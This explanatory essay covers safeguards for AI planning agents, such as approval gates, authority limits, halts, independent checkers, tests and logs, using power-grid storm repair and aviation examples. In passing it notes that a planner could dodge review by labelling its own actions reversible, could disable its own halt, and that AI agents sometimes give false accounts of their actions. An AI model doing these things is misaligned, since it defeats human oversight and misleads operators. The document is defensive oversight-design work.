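People cannot approve every action of a fast planner, so many AI developers and regulators now favour graduated oversight. People approve some actions in advance, monitor others and intervene if needed, and review the least risky ones only afterwards. They give the planner more freedom as its record improves. Under Singapore's guidance on AI agents, organisations should require approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually.

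Requiring approval only for irreversible actions gives reviewers more time to check each one. If only one in 50 of the 10,000 daily proposals is irreversible, the ten reviewers would have 72 minutes for each one they check instead of 86 seconds.

This safeguard misses harm that builds up from reversible steps. A planner could send eight crews north one at a time, and a manager could call any of them back. But by the time the river rises, none may be close enough to protect the substation. Approval also fails when the reviewer and the planner rely on the same false information, as at Minab. And if the planner itself decides which actions count as reversible, it can avoid review by labelling an action that way.

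Approval fatigue is another problem, though people may adapt to it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), McCain, Millar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let it act without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. This suggests that they had switched from approving each action to supervising the agent. It does not show that they interrupted at the right moments. Programmers can also usually undo an agent's mistakes, which may not be possible in other systems.

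Limits on delegated authority contain the harm from actions that nobody reviews. A utility might let its AI planner disconnect up to 2,000 homes in one district for up to an hour, causing at most 2,000 home-hours of outages. But if the planner may repeat this every hour, it could cause 20,000 home-hours of outages over a ten-hour night, so the utility also needs a limit on the total.

Limits like these still work when communications fail. Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional search-and-rescue drone with a chip that stores its rules and blocks any manoeuvre outside them. The drone's authority expires at limits set in its mission plan, even if nobody can reach it. They present this as a way to apply human judgement at machine speed, because an officer decides in advance what the drone may do.

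The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that rules written in advance leave out things that turn out to matter. They discuss an agent that runs an online shop. It could obey a maximum order value and a list of approved customers and still mislead those customers about prices. Similarly, the repair planner that left a remote village until last could do so without exceeding any limit on place, time or scale.

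Blycha and colleagues propose that the software refer doubtful cases to a person. If too many cases arrive, the system would narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver. That prevents a planner's referrals from exhausting its reviewer, but in a storm the doubtful cases would arrive fastest when the utility most needed the planner. The researchers are promoting their own proposal, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions.

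### Automatic halts

An automatic halt stops a planner when a measurement passes a limit, and it can act faster than any person. Trading halts are the best-known example. Gardhouse and colleagues identify two weaknesses. Somebody has to foresee what should trigger the halt, which is difficult when the agent works in unfamiliar situations. Reversing the agent's actions also requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist.

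In a storm room, it is usually safe to stop sending new orders, but freezing a switching operation halfway through might leave a line live that a crew believes to be dead. The planner should therefore finish the current sequence, or hand it to a dispatcher, before the halt takes effect. Some designers propose staged halts, in which the software first slows down, then loses access to certain equipment, and finally stops.

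The planner must not be able to switch off its own halt, so the halt has to run on separate equipment or software. The user must also control the halt. According to Small Wars Journal, the June memorandum requires contracts that bar suppliers from disabling critical military systems without federal approval. This stops a company from shutting down a planner mid-campaign, but it also means the armed forces can't count on the company to stop a faulty one quickly.

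In a system of systems, other members can also help halt an agent by refusing to cooperate with it. Blycha and colleagues suggest giving each agent a digital credential that its owner can cancel. If a utility cancelled its planner's credential, a neighbouring utility's computers would reject any further requests for crews, even if the planner was still running. But those computers would first have to receive the cancellation, and a storm may have cut the connection.

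### Independent checkers

Simple programs that check plans for basic errors are a better safeguard if they use their own data and people can verify how they work. AI reviewers can look for subtler flaws, but they may share the planner's blind spots.

Aviation has long relied on a checker of this kind. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which communicates directly with nearby aircraft and works independently of air traffic control. On July 1, 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the other received one to descend. A controller, unaware of this, told the first crew to descend. They obeyed him, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Pilots now have clear instructions to follow TCAS if a controller contradicts it. Any system with a checker therefore needs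 a rule, known to everyone involved, for which instruction to follow when two conflict.

A checker also has to be running. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the organisation that coordinated the grid across much of the American Midwest had software to warn of dangerous overloads. An analyst turned off its automatic mode to fix a problem, then forgot to turn it back on. Partly because of this, the coordinator's staff did not see the danger in time to help.

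### Tests on degraded data and practice without the machine

Developers usually test planners on clean data, but in a storm maps may be out of date, reports missing and messages contradictory. A better test would deliberately damage the data and check whether the planner detects the problem, requests help or produces a bad plan with high confidence. Such tests can reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt, but they cover only the kinds of damage that testers think of.

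The same method can test the reviewers. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff watch. This is useful because people miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search pictures for a particular kind of object. People missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Reviewers of a good planner are in the second situation, because its serious errors are rare.

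A command staff could likewise plant outdated entries in a practice target list, and a utility could plant closed roads in a practice repair plan. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between about 69 and 91 percent. Provided that the planted errors resembled real ones, the organization could use this measured rate instead of guessing how many errors its reviewers catch.

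Practice without automation keeps people able to take over. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some or all of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan their instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble working out the next step, recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without a map display. These mental tasks are closer to planning than steering is, so a staff should probably practise making whole plans as well as operating the equipment.

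Manual control has already helped a power grid recover from an attack. In December 2015, hackers took control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent staff to the substations to operate the switches by hand and restored power within hours.

### Logs and agreements between rivals

A log of the planner's data, proposals and orders, and of each human approval, lets investigators find the cause of a mistake afterwards, as they did after the Flash Crash, though it rarely prevents the mistake. It can also reveal a reviewer who approves everything within seconds. The planner shouldn't write the only log, because AI agents sometimes give false accounts of what they did. A log can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. If it records that a manager approved a plan, but not how long they had and what they could see, readers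 can't tell whether the manager had a real choice.

All these safeguards work within one organisation or alliance, so they can't stop two rivals' planners from reacting to each other. Preventing that requires an agreement between the rivals. As a precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Rivals could similarly promise to announce large exercises, keep a telephone line staffed, or wait for a set time before acting on a machine's warning.

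Advance notice helps only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after informing Russia, but the message didn't reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reportedly reached President Boris Yeltsin, who waited. An agreement to delay machine decisions would also be harder to verify than one about missile launches, because a launch is visible from space but outsiders can't see whether a machine planner is waiting for a person. Each side might suspect the other of cheating and remove its own delay.

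### The safeguards in a storm room

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss 20 percent of errors would together miss 0.8 percent. But if all three use the same outdated map, they may all miss an error it causes.

| Safeguard | Use in the storm | What could still go wrong | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for irreversible actions | The manager approves each order to energise a line. | Harmless-looking orders leave no crew near the substation. | Reasoning |
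| Limited authority | The planner may disconnect 2,000 homes in one district for an hour. | It stays within its limits and neglects the village. | Reasoning |
| Automatic halt | Orders stop when crews' positions don't match the map. | Nobody foresaw the right trigger. | Evidence from markets and grids |
| Independent checker | Software blocks power to any line with a crew on it. | The crew is missing from the checker's data. | Evidence from aviation and grids |
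| Degraded-data tests | Testers supply old road maps and false fault reports. | The real fault is of a new kind. | Reasoning, with some laboratory evidence |
| Practice by hand | Staff plan a large simulated storm without the software. | The simulation is too easy. | Evidence on lost skills, but not on how much practice is enough |
| Logs | A separate system records data, orders and approvals. | The harm happens before anyone reads them. | Evidence from investigations |
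| Agreements | Utilities that compete for the same repair crews give notice before claiming them. | One of them breaks the agreement. | Historical evidence, but none with AI planners |

The evidence for halts and checkers comes from decades of use in systems with stable rules and well-understood dangers, so it may not carry over to a planner that keeps finding new kinds of plan. The case for limiting authority and for requiring human approval only for irreversible actions rests mainly on logic, but the logic is strong. For example, a planner that cannot disconnect more than 2,000 homes cannot black out a city by disconnecting customers. A utility could get better evidence for all these safeguards at little expense by running the same simulated storm with and without a safeguard, planting the same errors each time, and counting how many get through.
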